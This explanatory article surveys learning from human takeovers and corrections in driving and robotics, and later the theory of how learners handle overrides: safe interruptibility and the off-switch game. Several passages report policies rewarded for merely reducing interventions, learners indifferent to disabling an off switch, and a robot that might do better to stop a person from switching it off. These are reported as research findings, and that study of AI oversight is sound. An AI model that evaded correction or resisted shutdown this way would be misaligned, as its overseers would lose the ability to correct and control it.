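In DAgger, the expert labels actions while the policy is driving. In a car, this would mean turning a steering wheel that has no effect. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) warn that this can be unsafe, and that people are likely to give worse labels because the machine seems to lag behind their inputs. A driver who gets no response may keep turning, so the recorded angle is larger than they would really use.

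In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person watches and takes over whenever they see fit. Only the actions they take while in control become new training examples. Kelly and colleagues tested the method in simulated and real driving and report that it outperformed both DAgger and behaviour cloning.

A person who decides when to intervene has to watch all the time. In robot-gated methods, the machine requests help. Ensemble-DAgger requests it when the policy is uncertain, and *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) when a situation is new or risky, within a set limit on human attention. However, a policy that is confident and wrong makes no request, and a person who receives a request has to take over a scene they may not have been watching.

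*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) compared several of these methods in a driving simulator with real people supervising. Each policy trained for 10,000 steps.

| Method | Who starts an intervention | Steps under human control | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble-DAgger | Machine | 3,800 | 36% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Machine | 3,200 | 45% |
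| Intervention Weighted Regression | Human | 5,200 | 23% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | Human | 4,900 | 46% |
| Predictive preference learning | Human, after seeing a forecast | 2,900 | 76% |

Behaviour cloning on 20,000 steps of human driving completed none of the test drives, while the human expert completed 95%. The robot-gated methods used less human time than the two ordinary human-gated methods, without a clear loss of success. But the success rates of the two human-gated methods differ by 23 percentage points, even though a human starts the interventions in both. How a method uses an intervention therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether a human or the robot starts it.

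### What a takeover is evidence of

Copying a correction makes sense if the machine was wrong, if it was wrong at the moment the person stepped in, and if the person's action was right. Each of these conditions can fail separately.

Drivers sometimes take over from a car that was doing nothing wrong. They may want a different lane, or distrust a manoeuvre that would have worked. Suppose a car does something wrong in one second out of every 1,000. Its driver corrects 90% of those errors and takes over needlessly in one second out of 2,000. About 64% of takeovers then follow a real error. If updates make errors ten times rarer and the driver's habits stay the same, that share drops to 15%. Drivers may learn to trust a better car and interfere less, but if they don't, takeovers become a less reliable sign of error as the policy improves.

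Even justified takeovers come late. If a car approaches a cyclist badly and the driver needs one second to react, a recording at ten frames a second will contain ten faulty frames before the takeover. If the training procedure treats everything before the takeover as acceptable, those ten frames become examples of how to approach a cyclist. A two-second correction adds only 20 frames of better driving, so a third of the examples from the incident show the mistake.

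Discarding the machine's frames, as HG-DAgger does, removes the bad examples, but the policy then learns only what to do when a cyclist is two metres ahead and never learns to move out earlier. Engineers can't fix this by relabelling the last second before every takeover, because the delay between the mistake and the takeover varies between drivers and situations. In the *Q-OIL* (2026) experiment, eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled, which may be well after the action that caused the stall.

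The same experiment tested whether the human's action was better than the robot's. *Q-OIL* compared the two using reference functions that estimate how well each action would turn out if the rest of the task went as well as possible. The human's action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. All eight people were familiar with operating robots remotely, but all were less efficient when intervening than when demonstrating the task from the start.

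Drivers can make bad corrections. A driver who has just taken over may steer with habits that suited a different speed, and a driver in a hurry may pull the wheel too hard. A panicked swerve enters the training data as the correct response to an obstacle. Robots have a similar problem at handover. *ROVE* (2026), which presents a method for humanoid robots, cites earlier work in which a mismatch at takeover made a robot's hand jump and perform worse afterwards. For this reason, it treats interventions as data of mixed quality.

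Most methods also treat the absence of a correction as evidence that the machine's action was acceptable, or at least not bad. That is reasonable with a test driver whose job is to watch, but an owner driving home may be distracted. A carmaker could count non-intervention as approval only when the cabin camera shows the driver looking at the road, although a camera can't detect daydreaming. Some drivers will also notice a small fault, such as passing a cyclist a little too closely, and decide it isn't worth the effort to correct.

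### Four ways to read one pull

Suppose a driver pulls the wheel left because the car is about to pass a cyclist too closely. A training procedure can use that correction in several ways.

| Signal | What the policy learns from the pull | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The corrective action | Steer this far left in this situation | The driver steered well |
| The fact of intervention | Avoid whatever leads to a takeover | The driver stepped in for a good reason |
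| A preference | Steering left was better than the machine's action | The driver improved on the machine, even if not by much |
| A revised objective | Cyclists need more room | The list of possible reasons includes the real one |

#### Penalising the need for correction

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) observe in *RLIF* that people often find a mistake easier to detect than to correct. In their example, a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, and a policy that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation. RLIF instead trains the policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step.

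Penalizing interventions also helps when a correction comes late. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) estimates the total future reward that follows each action, so the penalty also lowers the estimated value of earlier actions that led to the intervention. If each step of delay reduces the weight of a reward by 1%, an action that makes an intervention certain ten steps later still receives about 90% of the penalty.

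In simulation, Luo and colleagues paired a poor operator with a good judge of when to intervene. On a task in which a robot hand rotates a pen, the poorest operator performed at about 10% of the reference level. With that operator's interventions, RLIF reached 64% and HG-DAgger reached 29%. When the interventions came at random, RLIF reached only 28%. The improvement therefore depends on timing, which the simulated judge chose using a reference estimate of each action's value that real supervisors do not have.

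A test with a real arm and a human operator was more convincing. After six rounds and about 20 minutes of training, the robot inserted a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres on every attempt. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth in 95% of attempts. But the policy is penalised for interventions, not mistakes, so it could also raise its reward by making corrections less likely without performing any better.

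#### Preferring one action to another

Cai and colleagues' method shows the human a forecast so that they can intervene before the car does anything dangerous. Once a second, the simulator predicts where the car will go in the next ten steps if it repeats its current action, and draws the path on the screen. The human takes over if the path ends in a crash or leaves the road.

The drawback of stepping in early is that the policy never experiences the dangerous situations. Cai and colleagues fill the gap by assuming that the human would also prefer the same correction in the first $L$ situations along the predicted path. Each intervention thus yields several comparisons between the human's action $a^+$ and the machine's action $a^-$. For each comparison, training reduces the loss

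$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a^+ \mid s) - \beta \log \pi(a^- \mid s)\big)$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in situation $s$, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the human's action becomes more likely relative to the machine's. A second term makes the policy imitate the human's action directly.

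If $L$ is too small, the policy learns little about the danger ahead, but if it is too large, the label becomes wrong, because a driver who would steer slightly left now would steer much harder half a second later, when the cyclist is closer. The best value in the driving task was 4, or 0.4 seconds.

Both parts of the training were necessary. With a trained network standing in for the human, the full method completed 81% of test drives, compared with 42% for imitation alone and 4% for preferences alone. All the experiments were in simulation. Cai and colleagues also assume that the human always knows and demonstrates the best action, but *Q-OIL*'s figures suggest that this assumption is often false, at least for people operating a robot arm.

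*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) applies a similar idea to physical robots. An extended-reality display shows the operator the robot's planned motion in the actual workspace, so the operator can take over before the robot makes a mistake. The method then compares the robot's unexecuted plan with the operator's correction, which starts from the same position and covers the same length of time. This avoids guessing what the operator would have preferred in a situation that never happened.

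#### Inferring what the person wanted

A push can also change the controller's objective. Suppose a car chooses the path with the lowest cost

$$C = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

where $x_1$ is the distance from the lane centre in metres and $x_2$ is how far the gap to the cyclist falls short of 1.5 metres. The weights are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0.5$. Staying in the centre leaves the gap 0.8 metres too small and costs 0.4. Moving out by 0.8 metres costs 0.8, so the car stays in the centre until the driver pulls it out.

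A simple learning rule lowers the weight on whatever the driver's path has more of, and raises the weight on whatever it has less of:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \alpha\,(x_i^{\text{driver}} - x_i^{\text{planned}})$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, $w_1$ falls to 0.6 and $w_2$ rises to 0.9. The central path now has a cost of 0.72 and the driver's path 0.48, so the car moves out by itself next time. The new weights generalise much better than a copied steering angle because they apply to any cyclist on any road.

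But the weight on the lane centre has also fallen by 40%, so the car is freer to wander on roads with no cyclist, which the driver never asked for. Changing only $w_2$ would avoid this, but the central path would still have the lower cost (0.72 against 0.8), and the driver would have to correct the car again. It would also require a way to identify which weight to change. If the driver had been avoiding a pothole and the cost had no term for potholes, either rule would lead to a false conclusion.

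Other methods learn from small pushes without inferring an objective. According to *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), *CR-DAgger* lets an operator apply small corrections through a compliant interface while the robot's policy keeps running, then trains an additional policy to make similar adjustments, taking contact forces into account. *FlowCorrect* (2026) uses brief nudges relative to the robot's current position, on the grounds that full takeovers turn supervision into remote operation. Because the policy keeps running, nudges also avoid some of the disruption of a handover.

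### Corrections on working robots

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, combines corrections with the robot's own practice. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Robots attempt a task many times, people mark each attempt as a success or failure, and expert operators sometimes step in to correct a mistake.

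A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is finished. The training procedure uses these predictions to calculate each action's advantage, which is roughly the number of steps the action saved. If the network predicts 100 remaining steps, and 50 steps later predicts 30, the robot has saved 20. The procedure labels each action as positive or negative according to whether its advantage exceeds a threshold, and trains the policy on all the labeled data. When the robot runs, engineers give the policy the positive label as an input so that it produces positive actions.

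Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever their calculated advantage. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but they doubt that experts do. They note that a human stepping in disrupts the task, even experts are inconsistent, and corrections can't improve subtle qualities such as speed. In their view, corrections fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not have found, while the robot's own practice refines the details.

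Each round of training on cardboard box assembly used 600 attempts without help and 360 with interventions. Throughput, the number of successful boxes per hour, fell after the first round and had doubled after the second. The final policy succeeded about 90% of the time at both folding and labelling a box within ten minutes. On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, the method more than doubled throughput and roughly halved failures compared with a policy trained on demonstrations of the task.

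These results don't show how much the corrections contributed. Amin and colleagues also ran two rounds of T-shirt and shorts folding without any interventions, with 300 attempts in each. Success rose above 90%, and throughput rose by half over the two rounds. In another test without interventions, two rounds of 600 attempts taught the robot to fold a shirt with its collar facing up 97% of the time. Measuring the value of corrections would require training the box-assembly policy with and without them, using the same number of attempts.

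Other recent methods mostly give corrections less weight. *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) filters poor corrections out of its training data. It also records more frequently during interventions to capture fine movements. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses interventions as a reference that influences each update rather than as demonstrations to copy, and *Q-OIL* treats them as soft guidance. Giving corrections less weight fits the evidence on their quality, because copying every correction will often replace a good action with a worse one.

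### Takeovers in production cars

Carmakers can collect corrections on a scale that robot laboratories can't, because their customers supply them while driving. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which has a corresponding author who lists an address at the Chinese carmaker Changan, describes one use of such corrections in detail. The data come from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, supervised by ordinary drivers or safety testers. At each takeover, the car automatically saves a record of the 30 seconds before and after, including sensor data and the system's plans.

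After filtering, Ren and colleagues had 11,162 takeovers. In the raw records, navigation problems, such as failing to get into position for a right turn, accounted for 35.8% of the issues, lane changes for 33.5%, and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%.

The driving model plans the car's path for the next six seconds and updates that plan ten times a second. Direct imitation would train it to reproduce the path the car took, but for plans made just before a takeover, that path includes both the machine's error and the driver's late correction. Ren and colleagues therefore create alternative training paths in which the driver's correction starts between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier. At 50 km/h, starting 2.5 seconds earlier means starting about 35 metres farther back.

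Moving a correction earlier doesn't always improve it. The driver made it from a different position on the road, and some of the shifted paths run off the drivable area. Some takeovers were also unnecessary. So the alternatives also include the model's own 32 plans and random variations of them, for a total of 134 candidate paths.

A separate network scores the candidates. It learns from ordinary driving to give higher scores to paths close to the one the car took, and from takeovers to give the recorded path a lower score relative to the alternatives. The procedure replaces the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if another candidate scores clearly higher. It replaced the path in about 34% of the training examples in that window. When Ren and colleagues removed these restrictions, the procedure replaced 78% of the recorded paths during automated driving and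 the retrained model did slightly worse.

The models were tested in realistic reconstructions of difficult scenes from other takeovers. A run succeeded if the model produced valid paths and the car hit no vehicle, obstacle or kerb.

| Type of scene | Original model | Direct imitation | Ren and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 87% | 85% | 93% |
| Oncoming vehicle on a narrow road | 61% | 79% | 82% |
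| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 41% | 39% | 51% |
| Junction | 68% | 74% | 77% |
| Left turn across traffic | 43% | 64% | 72% |
| All 587 scenes | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

Direct imitation helped overall, so even unfiltered takeovers contain useful information. The new method succeeded in 37 more scenes than direct imitation, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The results for individual categories are less certain. The category closest to the cyclist example, passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic, has only about 49 scenes, so the drop from 41% to 39% is a difference of one scene.

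*TakeAD* (2025) had already combined DAgger with preferences between paths. Its takeovers came from a simulator, where the expert had information that the driving model lacked. When Ren and colleagues tried a similar form of preference on their own data, the success rate was 76.3%, compared with 81.4% for their method on the same scenes. Because that form treats the recorded takeover as the good example in each pair, the procedure replaced 29% of the recorded paths instead of 34%. Treating takeovers as good examples is safer when they come from an expert like the one in *TakeAD* than when they come from customers who react late.

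The other vehicles in the reconstructions follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. The driver behind does not respond if the retrained car brakes earlier than the original did, and an oncoming driver never slows to let it through. The success rates could therefore be too low or too high. They also can't be converted into a rate of crashes per kilometre, because the scenes were chosen for their difficulty. Ren and colleagues report no road test of their own, but they mention another system, World Engine, that used fleet recordings for training, with reported improvements in road tests.

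The test also counts only collisions and invalid paths as failures, so a car that passes within 20 centimetres of a cyclist succeeds, although most drivers would have steered away.

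## How a learner treats the actions that a human overrides

A correction can change a policy even if no engineer uses it as an example of good driving. Suppose a car is learning from rewards with a driver at the wheel, and the driver brakes where the policy had chosen to keep its speed. Depending on which action the training procedure credits with the resulting reward, the policy may learn to ignore the driver, to avoid places where the driver brakes, or to rely on the driver to intervene.

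### When the car does something the policy didn't choose

The usual model of training by reward is the Markov decision process. In each state $s$ the policy $\pi$ chooses an action $a$, which brings a reward and leads to a new state. The chances of reaching each new state depend only on $s$ and $a$. The model assumes that the car carries out whatever the policy chooses. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop this assumption. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a function

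$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

which gives the probability that the car carries out action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. If nobody interferes, this is just the policy's own probability of choosing $a$. A driver who likes to brake shifts some of the probability to braking. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who checks how the policy would behave elsewhere before letting it act. It covers mechanical faults too, such as a worn steering motor that misses some commands.

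For example, a car can take a slow route with a reward of 7, or a fast route that leads to a narrow bridge. The reward on the bridge is 10 for keeping its speed and 4 for braking. The policy would keep the car's speed, but the driver finds the bridge alarming and brakes on 60% of crossings.

Many learning methods keep a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they adjust the estimate for the action the car has just carried out:

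$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the new state, $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards (the example ignores discounting). The methods differ in which next action $a'$ they use to value the new state.

| Method | Next action used in the update | Value of the fast route | Route taken |
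|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimate | 10 | Fast |
| Virtual Sarsa | The one the policy would choose | 10 | Fast |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one the car carries out | 6.4 | Slow |
| Direct reward maximisation | None (it compares totals for whole trips) | 6.4 | Slow |

The 6.4 is the average of 10 and 4, weighted by how often each happens. Sarsa is an older method that normally uses the next action in the record. Langlois and Everitt split it into two versions because "the next action" has two meanings once somebody can override the policy. Direct reward maximisation includes evolution strategies, which try many variants of a policy and keep those that get the most reward.

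The Q-learning car earns an average of 6.4 per trip with the driver on board, which is less than it would earn on the slow route, and 10 without the driver. The better policy therefore depends on whether the driver will still be there after training. Empirical Sarsa changes routes once the driver brakes on more than half the crossings.

Suppose the policy has a third option on the bridge, easing off slightly, which the driver always accepts and which gives a reward of 8. Direct reward maximisation then takes the fast route and eases off. Empirical Sarsa still takes the slow route. Its table gives full speed a value of 10, the reward when the driver allows it, so at the bridge the policy would choose full speed and the driver would keep braking. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides when it picks a route, but ignores the chance that the driver will override its present action.

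Direct maximisation produced the best driving here because the driver objected to the speed and the policy slowed down. But the method would favour any policy that made the driver brake less often, including one that only seemed safer. Langlois and Everitt therefore ask whether each method rewards a policy for heading towards situations with fewer interventions, and whether it rewards a policy for adjusting its current action to avoid an intervention. Direct maximisation does both, empirical Sarsa does only the first, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa do neither. In Langlois and Everitt's small simulated tasks, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa produced policies that ignored interventions, while the other two methods produced policies that adapted to them.

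### What the guarantees require

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning's estimates converge, with probability one, to the correct values for a world without interventions. Virtual Sarsa's estimates converge to the same values if the policy gradually stops making random choices. Both results require that the adjustments to the estimates shrink at a suitable rate and that the car carry out every action in every state infinitely often.

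An override can prevent this. Learners commonly explore by choosing a random action on a small share of steps, but the driver can override those actions too. If the driver brakes on every crossing, the car never crosses the bridge at speed, and its estimate of the value of doing so never changes. If that estimate started at zero, the car rates braking as the best action and the fast route as worth 4, so it takes the slow route even with Q-learning.

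Less extreme drivers only slow the learning down. Suppose the car currently prefers the slow route but picks one of the two routes at random on 10% of trips. It then takes the fast route on 5% of trips. If the driver brakes on 60% of crossings, the car crosses at full speed on at most 2% of trips. If the driver brakes on 99% of crossings, that falls to at most one trip in 2,000.

Another problem with Empirical Sarsa is that its estimates converge only if a stable answer exists. Langlois and Everitt construct a case without one, in which the supervisor replaces one particular action only when the policy is sure to choose it. The action has the highest value as long as the policy might choose a different one. Once the policy is sure to choose it, the replacement makes it a bad choice, so no policy is best according to its own estimates.

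Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa both ignore overrides, although only Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another. Whether a method is off-policy is therefore a poor guide to how it treats overrides, though earlier researchers had suspected that this was what mattered. The proofs assume a table with a separate entry for every state and action. They do not cover neural networks, where an adjustment made at the bridge can change the estimates for other roads.

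### Which action goes into the log

These results assume that the log records the action the car carried out. If it records the action the policy proposed instead, the driver's action is missing from the data. The log then shows a proposal to keep speed, followed by an unexplained slowdown and a safe outcome, so the effect of the driver's intervention looks like a property of the road.

Suppose a car is approaching a wet bend. The policy can brake gently, which pays 6, or keep its speed, which takes the car off the road and costs 100. The driver can brake harder than the policy is allowed to, so a late rescue loses less time and pays 8. If the driver catches 98% of the mistakes, the log gives keeping speed an average value of

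$$0.98 \times 8 - 0.02 \times 100 = 5.84$$

The policy learns to brake. If the driver catches 99%, the average rises to 6.92, and the policy learns to keep its speed. So a more attentive driver during training produces a more dangerous policy, which will leave the road on every wet bend once nobody supervises it.

A learner trained on a log of executed actions learns the true value of keeping speed, −100, the first time the driver misses a mistake. If the driver catches every mistake, the log contains no example of keeping speed, and the learner's estimate remains a guess. That is still better than a confident but wrong estimate, because engineers can see the gap in the data and fill it in a simulator. The safest log records both the learner's proposed action and the executed action, and marks who chose the executed one.

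Sometimes the proposed action is the right one to learn from. If a steering motor ignores one command in ten and will keep doing so, the policy should plan around the fault. Langlois and Everitt note that recording the command makes the fault part of the environment, so even Q-learning takes it into account. This works only if the interference depends on what the policy chooses in the current state and not on the rest of the policy. Choosing which action to record therefore means predicting which interference will continue once the car is in use.

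Designers of safety filters face the same choice. A safety filter is a program that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it is unsafe. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic, the part of the learner that estimates values, on the executed action, because a critic trained on the proposed action would attribute outcomes to actions that never happened. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) states that on-policy methods must store the proposed action. The two recommendations are compatible because the critic estimates the value of what the car did, while an on-policy update changes how likely the policy is to repeat its own choice and so must use the action it proposed.

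*Safety Filtering While Training* also warns that a policy can grow dependent on the filter and do badly without it, but does not consider this a problem if the filter stays on. Two recent methods rely on that condition. *FAITH* (2026) trains a policy on the actions it proposed and the rewards it earned after filtering, so the policy adapts to the filter's interventions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, and its policies learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) offers a proof that training behind a filter need not lower the best performance a policy can reach.

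A policy can safely depend on a filter that stays on for the life of the car, but depending on a driver to correct it is dangerous because the driver may fall asleep or look at a phone. A policy trained under human supervision therefore needs to be tested without that supervision, presumably in simulation, before anyone relies on it.

Penalizing the policy for each rescue also reduces dependence. In the wet-bend example, a penalty of 1 lowers the logged value of keeping speed with the 99% driver from 6.92 to 5.93, just below the value of braking. But like the penalty Luo and colleagues used, this one also favors a policy that merely makes rescues less likely.

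### Safe interruptibility

Overrides can distort learning even if the reward is right. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore yields 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, although its owners consider carrying boxes in more important. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted runs from the data is likely to introduce another bias.

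They treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy instead of an event in the world. When the robot is in state $s$, it follows the combined policy

$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the interruption policy, such as stopping. $I(s)$ indicates whether the situation or an operator's signal calls for an interruption, and $\theta_t$ limits the probability that the robot complies. A learner is safely interruptible if $\theta_t$ can rise to 1 over time while the underlying policy $\pi$ still ends up choosing the actions that would be best if no interruption ever happened again.

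Q-learning meets this definition, but ordinary Sarsa does not. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by drawing the next action in its update from the robot's own policy. The same change makes Langlois and Everitt's virtual Sarsa ignore overrides. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the property for an idealised learner that could handle any computable, deterministic environment but could not be built.

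The definition lets $\theta_t$ start below 1 because a robot that always complies may never learn what the forbidden action is worth. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the robot ignores a share of interruptions equal to $c/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ counts its visits to that state and $c$ is a constant of at most 1. With $c = 1$, it ignores 10% of interruptions on its hundredth visit and 1% on its ten-thousandth. A smaller $c$ makes it comply more often but explore less. No carmaker could sell a car that ignores one press of the brake in ten, so this exploration would have to happen in a simulator or on a test track.

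Safe interruptibility also differs from the everyday idea of taking correction well, which includes learning from the correction. The Q-learning car yields to the driver's braking but takes the fast route again the next day, because its estimates don't reflect the driver's objection. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has designed the correct reward, in which case the car has nothing to learn from the objection. If the reward is wrong, perhaps because it omits how close the car passes to pedestrians on the bridge, a policy that doesn't account for the objection keeps the mistake.

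Orseau and Armstrong leave open how a learner should handle an interruption it knows about in advance, such as a nightly shutdown at two o'clock. A robot should not resist the shutdown, but it should first put down what it is carrying. A learner that assumes no interruption will happen has no reason to do so. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether every method can be made safely interruptible, and mention policy search, which adjusts a policy directly, as a doubtful case. Langlois and Everitt's result for direct reward maximisation suggests that the doubt was justified.

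### The off-switch game

A learner can also treat the human's decision as information. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is $U$. It can take the action at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the action and let the person decide.

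Suppose the robot believes the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$ on average. If the person always judges correctly, deferring is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ on average, because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

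The result holds only if the person's decision is linked to the action's value. If the robot were switched off at random half the time, proposing the action would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act at once.

People fall between these cases. If the person judges wrongly with probability $e$, whatever the action's value, deferring is worth

$$0.6(1-e)\times 10 - 0.4e \times 10 = 6 - 10e$$

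This falls below 2 when the person errs more than 40% of the time. Whenever the possible gain and loss are the same size and the robot leans towards acting, the threshold equals the robot's estimate of its own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 95% sure its action is right should therefore defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time.

Overconfidence therefore removes the robot's incentive to defer. Suppose the robot estimates a 95% chance that it is right but is right only 60% of the time, and the person errs 20% of the time. The robot acts and earns 2 on average, when deferring would have earned 4. A confident machine with a faulty sensor has the same problem as MCAS. Underconfidence also reduces the payoff, because the robot keeps asking about things it could have done by itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot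 can choose from.

They also model a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. The probability that the person allows an action of value $U$ is

$$\pi^{\text{H}}(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where the first $e$ in the denominator is the usual mathematical constant and $\beta$ measures how erratic the person is. With $\beta = 5$, the person misjudges an action worth 10 about 12% of the time and an action worth 1 about 45% of the time. If the robot's belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

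$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi^{\text{H}}}{dU}\right] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices follow the action's value. The second is what the corrections would cost if they were random.

This model is generous in assuming that drivers make fewer errors as the stakes rise. Drivers often make their worst corrections when the stakes are highest, such as a swerve just after a takeover, so their error rate may rise with the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty with the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

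### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) remove this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that the robot should sometimes act without asking, even if the person is perfectly rational.

In one example, an assistant has code that would delete some files. The user knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

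| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the question gives the user no information about the code. The user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average value of 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 7/4. The user can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, and the worst result of not asking is a loss of 1.

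A car and its driver often have different information. The radar may have detected a vehicle hidden by fog, while the driver has seen a cyclist's hand signal. Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information, or the machine less, can make the machine defer less often under the best strategy. More information never lowers the best achievable payoff, so a designer who wants deference for its own sake may have to accept a worse average result. In the example, an assistant that always asks gives up 3/4 of a point, but its user can stop every action.

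Both versions of the game have a single round and ignore the time and annoyance of answering the robot. If that burden exceeded 4 points per question in the earlier example, the robot would do better not to defer, even to a perfect judge. The robot also has to know how reliable the person is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a person with noisy judgement and private preferences, but still assumes that both players know the parameters of the game. A car would have to estimate the driver's reliability, which requires a model of the driver.

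### Indifference or deference

A learner that ignores overrides needs no model of the person, and its training never rewards it for avoiding overrides. These are large advantages for a steering controller, because engineers can test them without deciding how rational drivers are. But the learner also gains nothing from keeping the override working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier proposal by Soares and colleagues, which adjusts a machine's objective so that the machine loses nothing when it is switched off. They argue that such a machine is, at best, indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

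A machine that defers to a person values that person's control and can learn from the correction. But whether it defers depends on its own estimates of how likely it is to be wrong and how often the person errs. Those estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where correction matters most. In the game, the robot can also learn what the person wants only through the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if there were another source of information, the robot might do better to prevent the person from switching it off, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

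Indifference is better suited to steering and deference to slower decisions, because deference takes time. A car in the middle of a swerve cannot propose an action and wait, so a simple rule outside the trained network should give the driver authority, and the policy should learn as if the override were not there. A robotaxi stopped behind a stalled lorry can ask a remote helper with only a short delay, and the answer may be very useful. One car can also use both approaches. Engineers can keep overrides from distorting the reward estimates, then separately use the same overrides as evidence that the reward is wrong, with the cautions that apply to all corrections used as training data.

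### After the person lets go

Incentives matter only while something is still learning. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes interventions made before a policy is chosen, which the policy can adapt to, from those made afterwards, which it cannot. In the paper's terms, the training process adapts but the finished policy is frozen. If the carmaker retrains the policy on records from customers' cars, however, the driver's braking becomes part of training, and the choice of log matters again.

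Even a frozen policy can behave differently after an override if it has a memory. Conrad, Panda and colleagues tested this with simulated drones in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026). Their policies are recurrent, meaning they carry a running summary of their observations from one step to the next. The drones need this summary because their information about other aircraft is often late or missing.

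When a supervisor overrides the policy and steers the drone, the policy's memory keeps updating with observations from manoeuvres the policy did not choose. The ordinary recurrent policy receives the drone's recent turns as an input, but no input showing when the supervisor made them. After an override, its memory contained less usable information about the task and the drone was more likely to collide. Conrad and colleagues suggest that errors compound, because a poor action changes the flight path, which changes what the policy observes and remembers next.

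They then built three versions that take the interruption into account, by processing it separately, giving it its own memory, or controlling how much of the surroundings enters memory while it lasts. Compared with the ordinary policy, the best version had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions and 69% fewer mission failures caused by them, and it performed no worse when nobody interrupted. These are relative reductions, so they don't show how common the collisions were. The test was also limited to a simulated drone flying at constant speed in a flat plane. But the result shows a gap in both theories of correction, because a policy can have no incentive either way about overrides, or an incentive to allow them, and still fly badly for several seconds afterwards.

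Conrad and colleagues do not expect this problem in a controller that works out each manoeuvre afresh from current estimates. A lane keeper that reacts only to the latest camera image should therefore recover as soon as the driver lets go. A learned driving system that remembers a cyclist now hidden behind a van is more at risk.

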